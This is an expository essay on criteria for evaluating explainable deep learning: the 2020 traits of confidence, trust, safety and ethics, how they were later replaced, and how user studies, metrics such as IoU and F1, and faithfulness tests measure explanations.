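# Confidence, trust, safety and ethics as criteria for evaluating explainable deep learning

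## The four traits and where they come from

Explainable deep learning is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a deep neural network gives the outputs it does. Such networks help doctors diagnose disease, banks evaluate loans and cars avoid accidents, and in each case a person remains responsible for what follows. Researchers have mostly justified explanations by the judgements they would let that person make. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a survey for newcomers to the field, lists four such judgements, which it calls traits: confidence, trust, safety and ethics. Roughly, the user wants to know whether the network's reasons match her own, whether she can stop checking its decisions, whether it will do harm, and whether it stays within her moral principles.

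The four terms are ordinary words, and other authors use some of them to mean different things. The list was also removed from the survey about seventeen months after it first appeared.

### What a network computes

A deep neural network is a long calculation that uses many numbers set during training. For example, a network that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia takes an image as a grid of brightness values and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the hospital treats as the probability that the patient has pneumonia. A radiologist sees this number with an explanation of it and has to decide what to do for the patient.

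Between the grid and the number lie layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit multiplies the values that reach it by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming values, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Units in the first layer take in pixels, units in the second take in the first layer's outputs, and so on up to the final probability.

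Developers gather N X-rays that doctors have labelled, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights to lower the average error, (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). In this formula, f(xᵢ) is the network's answer for the i-th X-ray, yᵢ is the doctor's label, and L is a penalty that grows with the difference between them. The formula measures how closely the answers match the labels, not the reasons for the answers. Suppose the ward that treats most of the pneumonia patients stamps a small marker on its X-rays. Weights that respond to the marker will then lower the error, and the formula includes no reward for using the lungs instead. Researchers call such a marker a spurious cue because it predicts the answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it.

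An engineer can print out every weight in a network and follow every multiplication. But a standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels supplies 150,528 input values, and a large network has millions of weights. Each unit in the first layer mixes many pixels, and each unit in the second mixes those mixtures, so a weight twenty layers up has no meaning that anyone could state in radiological terms.

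Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes two tests that such a network fails. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning of its own. Lipton adds that simpler kinds of model can fail too. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to take in than a compact neural network. (Human brains fail both tests as well, as he points out.)

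### What explanations look like

If nobody can read the calculation, the radiologist needs some other kind of explanation. Ras and colleagues define an explanation as any information that helps a user understand, and tell others, why a model shows some pattern of decisions or how it reached a single decision. This definition is broad enough to cover quite different things.

The most common explanation for images is the heatmap, or saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the X-ray that a method scores as important to the output. One way to compute the scores is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly (the partial derivative of the output with respect to the pixel). Another is to slide a grey patch across the image and record how far the probability falls as the patch covers each region. Lipton warns that the derivative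 only describes the network's behaviour very close to that image, so the map may look quite different after a single pixel changes.

A developer can also train a simpler model, such as a short weighted list of features or a small decision tree, to copy the network's outputs, and then show the user that model. The LIME method, for example, fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around a single input. In explanation by example, the system compares the new X-ray with the training images, using the values that the network computes in its inner layers, and shows the radiologist the closest matches. Doctors do something similar when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

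An explanation can also be text, where a second model writes a sentence such as "cloudy area in the lower left lung". Text is the easiest kind of explanation to read and perhaps the easiest to misjudge. Lipton describes a game-playing system of this kind, whose designers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations. Its sentences may sound right but fail to describe how the playing model chose its moves. The same could happen with a model that learned to write from radiologists' reports.

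Those methods mostly add an explanation to an existing network. Some designers instead build the explanation into the calculation. In a prototype network, for instance, the output is a weighted sum of the image's similarities to a set of learned typical cases. A user who sees those cases and their weights therefore sees part of the actual calculation. Ras and colleagues count this as an advantage, though they say that a user can only partially trace how the network reached its answer.

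### Why users wanted them

Engineers usually score a model by comparing its outputs with the correct labels on examples kept out of training. Lipton argues that people ask for explanations when this score leaves out something they care about, because the real aim is hard to write as a formula or because the model will be used in conditions that differ from the test set. His example is hiring software, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law at once, although developers can rarely optimise for ethics or legality directly.

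Many authors have filled the gap with trust. *Contextual Trust* (2023) collects some of their statements. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee write that interpretable predictions help to create appropriate user trust, and Been Kim calls transparency a major factor in establishing trust. Došilović and colleagues, surveying the field in 2018, describe trust as "hard to formalize and quantify" and say that researchers therefore usually take interpretability and explainability as intermediate goals. The risk is that reaching an intermediate goal may not bring the final one nearer, so researchers need separate evidence that it does.

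The same thinking shaped the field's name. David Gunning of DARPA, the US military's research agency, defined explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) as techniques that would let people understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage their AI partners. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) quote this definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* but object that it leaves out other purposes, such as fairness and confidence.

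Lipton was less patient with all this. He found that papers declared their models interpretable without saying what the word meant or why anyone should want it, so he went through the literature and sorted the motives into five desiderata:

- **Trust.** Lipton finds several meanings here. If trust is only the belief that a model performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model earns it and explanations have no work left to do. It could also mean feeling at ease with a model, or expecting it to do well on the real task as opposed to the test. Or it could mean being comfortable with handing over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. A model that errs only where people err costs nothing to rely on, while one that fails on easy cases may always need supervision.
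- **Causality.** Researchers hope to find causes in what a model has learned, although training only rewards association. An explanation might at best suggest a hypothesis for someone to test by experiment.
- **Transferability.** A model should keep working when conditions change. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model of the risk of dying from pneumonia (a risk model, not an X-ray reader) rated patients with asthma as safer than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the very care that kept them alive.
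- **Informativeness.** Sometimes a person makes the decision and wants material for it, such as similar past cases, more than she wants a verdict.
- **Fair and ethical decision-making.** Courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and a good accuracy score gives little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race.

Lipton already discusses trust and ethics under the names used in 2020. Safety does not appear as a category, although much of what Lipton says about changing conditions would fit under it.

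In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) report that Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years, with little agreement on what the word meant. They argue that criteria like these create a need for interpretability. People want systems to be safe and non-discriminatory as well as accurate, but often cannot specify such criteria completely. Nobody can list every situation in which a partly self-driving car might fail, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Developers therefore cannot test for such a criterion exhaustively or train for it directly. But if the system can explain its reasoning, a person can check that reasoning against the criterion. Doshi-Velez and Kim call interpretability "a popular fallback" for such cases.

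They call the gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. They cannot quantify incompleteness this way, because something is missing from the statement of the problem itself. In the pneumonia example, a network that has seen few X-rays of children gives uncertain answers about children, and its developers can estimate how uncertain. But if nobody thought about the ward's marker, no estimate includes that risk. A heatmap that highlights the corner of the image might reveal it.

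Some systems therefore need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim say this is the case when either mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem and tried the system in practice so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. They give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of systems that work without human intervention. They also note that research on fairness and privacy advanced quickly once researchers had written down formal definitions, without any help from interpretability. So when someone can state and measure a criterion, it is better to measure it and treat explanation as a fallback.

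The argument depends heavily on the explanation matching how the network worked. Otherwise, the radiologist can check the reasoning on her screen without learning about the network. Lipton had already warned that developers who tune explanations to please users might, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

### The list of 2020

The survey by Ras and colleagues first came out in April 2020 with Xie as first author, so some writers cite it as Xie et al. This version defined a trait as a property of a network that a user needs in order to evaluate its output. Traits were thus the criteria for explainable deep learning, and a researcher could show that a network had one by inspection, a metric or a user study. Schmidt's master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), briefly restates the four traits.

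Users have high confidence in a network when the reasoning behind its decisions often matches their own. For example, a radiologist gains confidence when the heatmaps repeatedly mark the regions she would have examined herself.

A user trusts a model once she no longer needs to validate its decisions. This requires satisfactory testing and enough experience to see that the results usually meet her expectations.

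Safety applies to networks whose decisions affect people's lives. Such a network should behave consistently, avoid choices that could hurt the user or society, stay reliable under all operating conditions, and give feedback on how those conditions influence it.

Ethics depends on each user's moral principles, which the user may write down as a code for the system's decisions to follow. Features such as religion, gender or disability require great care, as do proxies for them, such as a person's neighbourhood.

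Confidence in a network depends partly on who is using it. It may rise or fall when a first-year trainee replaces a senior radiologist, even though no weight has changed. Ethics also depends on the user, since two people with different principles can apply the definition correctly and still judge the same network differently. Much of safety does not depend on the user. The four traits therefore do not all describe the network alone, and an explanation that helps with one of them may not help with the others.

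Later versions of the survey's introduction also describe the kind of rationale that produces trust in a decision. It should be easy to interpret, relatable to the user, connected to the context or to her earlier experience, and reflective of her own intermediate thinking. All four conditions concern how well the rationale fits the user, and none requires it to be true of the network. Elsewhere, Ras and colleagues do ask that explanations for critical decisions be ones the user trusts to be faithful to the network's actual process, but even this wording is about what the user believes.

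### The same words in another survey

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had reviewed about 400 contributions a few months earlier and drawn nine goals of explainability from them. They remark that almost no two of the papers fully agree on what an explainable model should achieve. Set beside the four traits, their goals look like this:

| Trait in the 2020 survey | Nearest goal in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | What changes |
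|---|---|---|
| Confidence: the network's reasons match the user's | Confidence: a generalisation of robustness and stability | Same word, different subject. The goal concerns how steadily the model works and has nothing to do with the user's reasons. |
| Trust: the user need not validate decisions | Trustworthiness: confidence that the model will act as intended | The idea recurs. The emphasis moves from what the user does to how the model behaves. |
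| Safety: consistent, reliable, avoids harm | No goal of this name | Parts of it fall under confidence and under transferability (knowing a model's limits). |
| Ethics: decisions respect the user's principles | Fairness: includes ethical analysis of a model and the detection of bias in its data | Large overlap under a narrower name. |
| No counterpart | Causality, transferability, informativeness, accessibility, interactivity, privacy awareness | Several of these concern what people can learn from a model or do with it. |

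The confidence row is the most likely to mislead. A paper that reports high confidence in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' sense has shown only that a model is stable, and a model can be perfectly stable while relying on a marker that identifies the hospital ward.

Their review also gives a rough idea of how often researchers pursue each goal. It notes that several authors regard trustworthiness as the primary aim of explainable AI, yet it lists only nine works under that goal, compared with fifteen for confidence, fourteen for fairness and more than a hundred for informativeness. These figures depend on how the reviewers sorted the papers, so small differences mean little. Still, the gap between nine and a hundred suggests that researchers invoke trust far more often to justify explanations in general than as the stated aim of a particular paper. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also argue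 that a model can be trustworthy without being explainable, and that its ability to induce trust may be the wrong test of whether it is explainable.

### How the list disappeared

Ras and colleagues posted a revised version of their survey in September 2021, and Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022) published *Explainable Deep Learning* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* the following January. Neither text includes the list of confidence, trust, safety and ethics. Both now use the word "traits" for fidelity, consistency, stability and comprehensibility, in a short passage on what makes a good explanation. The passage says researchers discuss these four most often, but it does not define them. In their usual senses, fidelity (often called faithfulness) is how accurately an explanation reports what the network computes, and comprehensibility is how well people understand the explanation.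 An explanation method is consistent if it explains similar networks similarly, and stable if it explains similar inputs similarly.

The journal version keeps one remnant of the old list. It introduces research on fairness and bias by relating it to "the ethics trait discussed above", but no earlier passage discusses an ethics trait.

The earlier list describes networks and the later one describes explanations, so the two are compatible. Suppose the pneumonia network does rely on the marker, and a heatmap shows this accurately, consistently across similar X-rays, and clearly enough for any radiologist to understand. The heatmap does well on fidelity, stability and comprehensibility, but the network is still unsafe. The later list adds a check on the step that Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument depends on, since nobody can use an unfaithful explanation to judge whether a network is safe. Someone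 still has to judge the network itself, and Ras and colleagues keep that purpose in the journal version. They ask in its introduction how a person accountable for a decision can trust a network's recommendation and justify using it, and in its closing pages they call for methods that make networks trustworthy, a line of research they describe as only beginning.

Schmidt's later thesis uses the four original traits. It dates from April 2021, five months before the revision, so it doesn't show a preference for the old list over the new one. Its use of the traits is typical. Schmidt presents them as what explanation methods generally try to improve, and hopes his own methods will increase trust and confidence in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. His reported results measure how well his classifiers perform on kinds of images that were not in their training data.

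Other researchers have since acknowledged that the link between explanations and the qualities of a system is unsettled. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems, discusses the seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Union expert group, which include safety and fairness. The manifesto accepts that explanations could help with most of the seven, but it reports that people mainly connect them with one, transparency and explainability, and that the sources contradict one another even about that. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes robustness criteria that explanations should meet before anyone bases trust on them. The paper is purely conceptual, and the studies it cites show only that explanations that fail the criteria damage trustworthiness. It leaves future experiments to test whether explanations that meet the criteria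 go with credible results, using benchmarks where researchers already know the correct explanation.

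## How a trait can be shown: by inspection, by a metric or by a study of users

To show that a trait is present, an evaluator must know what the trait belongs to, and the 2020 text is ambiguous about this. Ras and colleagues define a trait as a property of a network, but they do so in a section headed "The Traits of an Explanation". In the same section they write that confidence grows when the network's rationale agrees with the user's thinking, and this confidence is the user's. A trait could therefore belong to the network, the explanation or the user.

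One way to sort this out is to change one of the three and keep the other two fixed. Suppose the hospital keeps its pneumonia network and its radiologists but replaces the heatmaps with written explanations. The radiologists' confidence may rise or fall, because they now see different reasons. The network will still miss exactly the same patients. (The ward may become safer or more dangerous if the radiologists now overrule the network in different cases, but that is a fact about doctors and network working together.)

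The four traits then divide as follows:

- **Confidence** belongs to the user.
- **Trust** covers two things: whether the network's decisions still need checking, which is a fact about the network, and whether the user has stopped checking them, which is a fact about her.
- **Safety** belongs to the network in its working conditions, with one exception. The requirement to tell the user how those conditions influence decisions is about the information she gets, so it is closer to a requirement on explanations.
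- **Ethics** is a relation between the network's decisions and the user's principles. A new kind of explanation changes neither, though it may make the fit between them easier to judge.

Confidence, trust, safety and ethics are used to evaluate explanations, but none of them is mainly a property of the explanation. An explanation is evidence about a network, and it can be faithful or unfaithful, clear or unclear. A test that measures users' responses may reveal little about the network. If radiologists report high confidence on a questionnaire, that is direct evidence about the radiologists, but it is evidence about the network only if their confidence depends on how the network works.

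### Three ways to show a trait

In their survey, Ras and colleagues accept three ways of showing a trait. It may be self-evident, as when a visualisation highlights keywords that make a network's classification of a sentence look reasonable. Researchers may also measure it with an "error" metric specific to that trait, or evaluate it in usability studies. Ras and colleagues do not give a metric for each trait. The clearest one they give is test accuracy, which they call a direct measure of trust.

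Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real job. For example, radiologists all see the network's answer when they diagnose patients, but only some see a heatmap, and researchers compare how many cases of pneumonia each group misses. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much another human's explanation would have helped.

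In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Volunteers with no medical training might see an X-ray with its heatmap and guess whether the network answered "pneumonia", regardless of whether that answer was right. They might also see two heatmaps and pick the better one. Such studies are cheaper and can include many more people.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. For example, a program might count the separate regions a heatmap marks, on the assumption that a map with fewer regions is easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have supported the assumption, but they also accept them when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

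Usability studies can be application-grounded or human-grounded, and metrics are mostly functionally-grounded. Self-evidence has no level of its own. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that much of the field relies on "you'll know it when you see it", which they accept as a first check but not as a way to compare methods. It is also hard to locate a fault by inspection. If a heatmap marks the corner of the X-ray, the network may have used the ward's marker, or the network may be sound and the heatmap wrong. The heatmap looks the same in both cases, so a test of faithfulness is needed to tell them apart.

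Doshi-Velez and Kim also differ from Ras and colleagues in evaluating explanations rather than networks. If a heatmap reveals that a network relies on the ward's marker, the explanation has succeeded even though the network has failed.

### Can an accurate network pass without an explanation?

According to Ras and colleagues, a network "promotes explainability" if it has any trait justifiably related to explainability. Trust is one of their four traits, and they say that under ideal conditions a network with a perfect test score may be fully trusted. Their example is a network that reads handwritten digits well enough to sort post. Together, these statements imply that the digit reader promotes explainability even though it gives no reasons for its answers. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave postal sorting as an example of a system that needs no explanation.

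The words "justifiably related" might exclude the digit reader, depending on whether the type of trait or the particular demonstration must be related to explainability. The more natural reading is that the type of trait must be related. All four traits then qualify, since Ras and colleagues introduce them as traits associated with explainability, and the digit reader passes. If the demonstration must be related, the digit reader fails, because no explanation contributed to its test score. Some of the surrounding text supports this stricter reading, since the same section begins by requiring an algorithm to give out information that lets a user relate input features to the output. But the stricter reading makes the rule nearly circular, because one must already know whether an explanation contributed before one can say that the network promotes explainability.

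They warn about accuracy because test data may be unrepresentative and conditions may change, and they conclude that the best way to evaluate trust is to observe a system over time, including its internal processing. They call explainability research "one avenue" for enhancing trust, which allows for others. A network with a long record of correct diagnoses, for example, could earn a lot of trust without providing heatmaps.

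A better rule would give credit only where the explanation changes either the trait or how well the user can judge it. Testing this means comparing the same network with and without its explanations. The digit reader is equally accurate both ways, so it would get no credit for explainability. Under this stricter rule, a single convincing picture would no longer count as evidence, because it comes with no comparison.

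### How often researchers gather each kind of evidence

Two large reviews have counted how researchers evaluate explanations in practice. One of them, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), examined papers that introduced an explanation method. A third of these papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look right, which is inspection in the survey's sense. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study; some did both. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, so about one in twenty of all the papers tested its method with them. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence tended to fall, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%.

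Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, arrived at a far lower figure. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications. The two reviews count different things:

| | Nauta and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the total | 312 that introduce an explanation method | 18,254 with explainability terms in the title or abstract |
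| Where they come from | Twelve major computer science conferences, 2014–2020 | Scopus, roughly the last decade, including preprints |
| How the reviewers found tests with people | They read the main text of every paper | They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation", then reviewed the 253 matches |
| Papers that tested with people | 22% | 128 papers, or 0.7% |

The 0.7% is best read as a minimum, because Suh and colleagues could find a human test only if the title or abstract mentioned it in terms their search covered. The search paired "human" or "user" with words like "test", "feedback" and "interview", but not with "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Nauta and colleagues' 22% is about three times that, though it covers a narrower set of papers from selective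 conferences. Neither number is the share for the whole field, but both reviews find that most papers do not test their explanations on people.

Of the 253 matches, 16 were off topic, and 109 of the remaining 237 contained no human evaluation. Some of those 109 had only compared their explanations with data that people had labelled earlier. The 128 that did test with people vary a lot in quality. Thirteen did not report how many participants they had, and some had only two or three experts. Suh and colleagues also found studies that only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation.

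Both reviews are about explanations, so their figures do not show how often anyone has demonstrated one of the four traits. Nauta and colleagues exclude a network's accuracy from their count, so the digit reader's accuracy would not be included. They also exclude studies that use explanations to find out whether a network is fair or biased. A paper that used heatmaps to expose the ward's marker would therefore not count, although it would provide a good deal of evidence about safety.

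Even a quantitative evaluation may measure something other than the network's behaviour. Of the papers with such evaluations, 73 tested only one property of the explanation, often coherence, meaning agreement with what people already believe. A heatmap that highlights the lungs in a chest X-ray scores well on coherence even if the network relied on a marker elsewhere in the image.

### Ratings and the ability to predict

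In the simplest user studies, researchers ask people what they think of an explanation, while harder studies require people to use it. Lipton called a model simulatable if a person could work through its calculation. Experimenters usually use the term less strictly, to mean that a person can predict the model's output on a new input. If a radiologist has learned from heatmaps that the network responds to a ward's marker on the X-ray, she should predict that it will output "pneumonia" even for a healthy patient from that ward. Someone who only knows how to read X-rays would wrongly expect the network to find no pneumonia.

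In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this ability with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students used one of five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives rules under which the output should stay the same; similar cases from a prototype network; a series of small edits that would flip the output; or a combination of these four.

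In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new ones. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its output and predicted the network's output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The change in accuracy between the two rounds estimates the effect of the explanations.

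Two details of this design keep students from scoring well without understanding the network. In the forward test, students never had to predict the network's output for an example they had seen explained, because they could almost read the output from a LIME explanation. Hase and Bansal also used equal numbers of examples that the network got right and wrong, so a student who always gave the true label would match the network's output only half the time.

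Most explanations had no clear effect on users' accuracy. LIME raised it by 11.3 percentage points (±8.8) on the income data, from an average of about 71%, and the prototype explanations raised it by 9.5 points (±8.6) in the counterfactual tests. Only these two of the twenty reported comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins are so wide that some of the other methods may also help, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge.

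The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations were among the highest rated, scoring 5.1 on the income data, but they improved accuracy on that data by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal then checked whether students were more often right after an explanation they had rated highly. On the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was similar. They found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, but they did not show that the two are unrelated, since these ranges include gains of about five points per step, which would be useful.

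Other experiments have given similar results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study in which highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about it. According to Hase and Bansal, participants in that study saw explanations for the same items they had to predict, which should have made the task easier. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* also mentions a more favourable study, in which people predicted outputs from the explanations alone and found some kinds of explanation useful. Its own experiment alternates learning and testing because some of the students in Hase and Bansal's study had found it difficult to remember what they had learned.

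### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers now use a language model in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) replicated and extended one such procedure, ConSim. In ConSim, a language model receives a description of a text-classification task, examples of a network's outputs and explanations of those outputs, then predicts the network's outputs on new texts. The replication broadly reproduced ConSim's ranking of explanation methods but raised doubts about what the scores mean.

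Without explanations, given only the task and the names of the classes, the language models predicted the network's output more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The network had classified half of the test texts correctly and half incorrectly, so labelling every text correctly would score only 50%. To reach 70%, a language model had to reproduce at least 40% of the network's mistakes without having seen any of its outputs. Perhaps the same texts mislead both. Explanations improved the predictions only slightly for three of the four language models and did not help the fourth.

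Two methods for explaining a network that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons got the same average score, 0.712, even though one gave words like "teeth" and "dentistry" as signs of a dentist and the other gave words like "professor" and "faculty" as signs against one. Poché and colleagues suspect that the language model mostly solves the classification task on its own, though they say they have not proved that it ignores the explanations. Explanations helped more when the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance.

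The original procedure replaced class names with labels like "Class_1" to prevent this shortcut. Poché and colleagues then tested an explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It beat all the real methods, although it contained no information about how the network worked. They recommend including such an explanation as a control and testing on more of the network's errors.

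Their experiments replicate an automated procedure, so they neither confirm nor weaken Hase and Bansal's results with students. The shortcut they describe could still affect people. A good radiologist can predict most of an accurate network's answers by diagnosing the patients herself, and in a test with few network errors, her skill would be mistaken for an effect of the heatmap.

### When prediction is the wrong task

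Even a well-designed prediction test measures something that users rarely do at work. A radiologist has to decide about a patient, and she may barely glance at the heatmap. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared the two situations directly. They call predicting the AI's answer a proxy task. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use the same term for tests without people.)

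In both experiments, online participants saw 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong on six. It explained each decision with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised, and the participants who received explanations saw both kinds. In the proxy experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations.

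People doing the proxy task preferred explanations that showed similar meals, and they trusted the AI that gave them slightly more (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale). People making their own decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients and trusted that AI more (3.68 against 3.44). A designer relying on the proxy task would have chosen the explanation that users liked less in practice.

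But following the users' preference would have been a mistake too. Participants making their own decisions were about equally accurate with either explanation when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they still found the correct answer 63% of the time with similar meals but only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, the explanation they trusted more. Ratings are the right way to measure trust as a feeling, but here they did not show which explanation better helped users catch the AI's mistakes.

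Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly identical set-ups and obtained the same main results, which makes a chance finding less likely, though it isn't an independent replication. The differences in trust were small, and the task had little in common with medicine. Besides the task, the wording of the explanations differed slightly between the two experiments, and only the proxy group saw the true fat content, so the reversal in preference may have more than one cause. The comparison between trust and accuracy avoids this problem because it comes from the same people doing the same task.

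Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, whereas people with a decision to make can accept the recommendation without studying them. A smaller study is consistent with this. Eleven people made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants pay more attention to the explanations.

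## Confidence: whether the network's reasons match the user's

In Ras and colleagues' definition, confidence depends on a match between the user's own thinking and the network's "rationale". They put the word in quotation marks because a network only performs a fixed calculation. The user connects parts of that calculation with features of the input or the surroundings. If the network's decisions also match what a sensible person would decide, she begins to see the calculation as a line of thought like hers. She may gain confidence without a heatmap, for example by watching a trained robot act as a person would.

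The user also has to see the network's wrong decisions, because if she sees only correct ones, she never learns when she should not be confident. Ras and colleagues want her to be able to answer "When does this DNN [deep neural network] work or not work?"

These two requirements are less closely connected than they seem. Suppose a radiologist sees fifty correct answers from the pneumonia network, each with a heatmap over the part of the lung she would have examined. Her confidence will be high. She then sees ten wrong answers, eight of them for patients who were too ill to stand for the X-ray. She now knows to check the network's answers for such patients, but she learned this from the errors and did not need the heatmaps.

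### Other things called confidence

The same literature also uses "confidence" in several other ways. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for pneumonia on an X-ray. This number is its model confidence. The radiologist reads the explanation and thinks there is a 70% chance that the network's answer is right. She then makes her own diagnosis and feels 95% sure of it, perhaps because she has also examined the patient. In the survey, user confidence means her belief that the network reaches its answers for reasons like hers, which none of these numbers measures. She could hold that belief firmly and still think this particular answer is wrong, just as she might disagree with a colleague who had the same training.

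Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use "confidence" to mean a model's stability. They also want an explainable model to include information about how reliable it is in its working conditions, which is close to what Ras and colleagues want the user to learn from errors.

### Measuring agreement

To measure agreement without asking users how they feel, researchers can have people mark their reasons on the input and compare the marks with the explanation. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the person's marks and the explanation divided by the number in at least one of them. If a radiologist marks 100 pixels and a heatmap highlights 80, with 60 in common, together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5.

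The F1 score uses the same counts. Of the heatmap's 80 pixels, 60 lie in the radiologist's region, so precision is 0.75. Those 60 pixels make up 60% of her region, so recall is 0.6. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. The same heatmap can score 0.5 or 0.67, so a score means little unless the paper names the measure. A heatmap also gives every pixel a graded value, so someone has to choose a cut-off before counting pixels.

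*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these measures into a benchmark for networks that read text. In its seven datasets, which include film reviews and reports of medical trials, people have marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. Token F1 compares individual tokens (words or pieces of words). The IoU score counts a whole passage as a match if its IoU with a human-marked passage is above 0.5, so the heatmap in the example would narrowly fail to match. For explanations with graded scores, a further measure summarises precision and recall over all possible cut-offs.

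People do not agree perfectly with one another either. Individual annotators' marks had an average F1 of 0.62 against the majority's marks in a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and 0.87 in a dataset of factual claims to verify. A network that scores 0.6 on the first dataset may therefore agree with people about as well as they agree with one another. Annotators also often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify the answer, which penalises a network that used a different but equally good sentence. To reduce this, DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in some of the test documents.

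A network can do its task very well and still score close to zero on agreement. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports results for a system in which one network selects words from a film review and a second classifies the review from those words alone. The version trained without human-marked reasons scored 92.0 out of 100 for classification, 32.2 for token F1 and 1.2 for agreement on whole passages. It probably picked scattered words from phrases that people had marked in full. Training on human marks raised the passage score to 12.4 and left the classification score almost unchanged, at 91.4.

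The second network receives only the selected words, so DeYoung and colleagues regard explanations of this kind as faithful by construction. If they are right, the system showed people the words its classifier had used, and those were hardly ever the words people would have marked.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it describes what the network computes. Many papers on explanation had conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that agreement with human annotations measures only plausibility, and DeYoung and colleagues accept that this is true of their own benchmark.

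The worked example shows why, since the calculation that gave an IoU of 0.5 used only the radiologist's marks and the heatmap's marks. If a technician replaced the network but left the heatmap on the screen, the IoU would still be 0.5.

Asking people whether an explanation is faithful doesn't help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could answer would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human annotations have a similar weakness, because they reflect how the annotator thinks the task should be done. An explanation of a wrong answer should show what went wrong, and doing so may lower its agreement with the annotations.

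A test of faithfulness has to involve the network. DeYoung and colleagues remove the words that an explanation marks as important and record how far the network's probability for its original answer falls:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Here x is the input, r is the marked part and m is the probability. If covering the marked region of an X-ray lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.30, the difference is 0.60 and the region mattered. If the output only falls to 0.88, the region mattered little. DeYoung and colleagues offer this measure as a starting point and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats the question as open, noting that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

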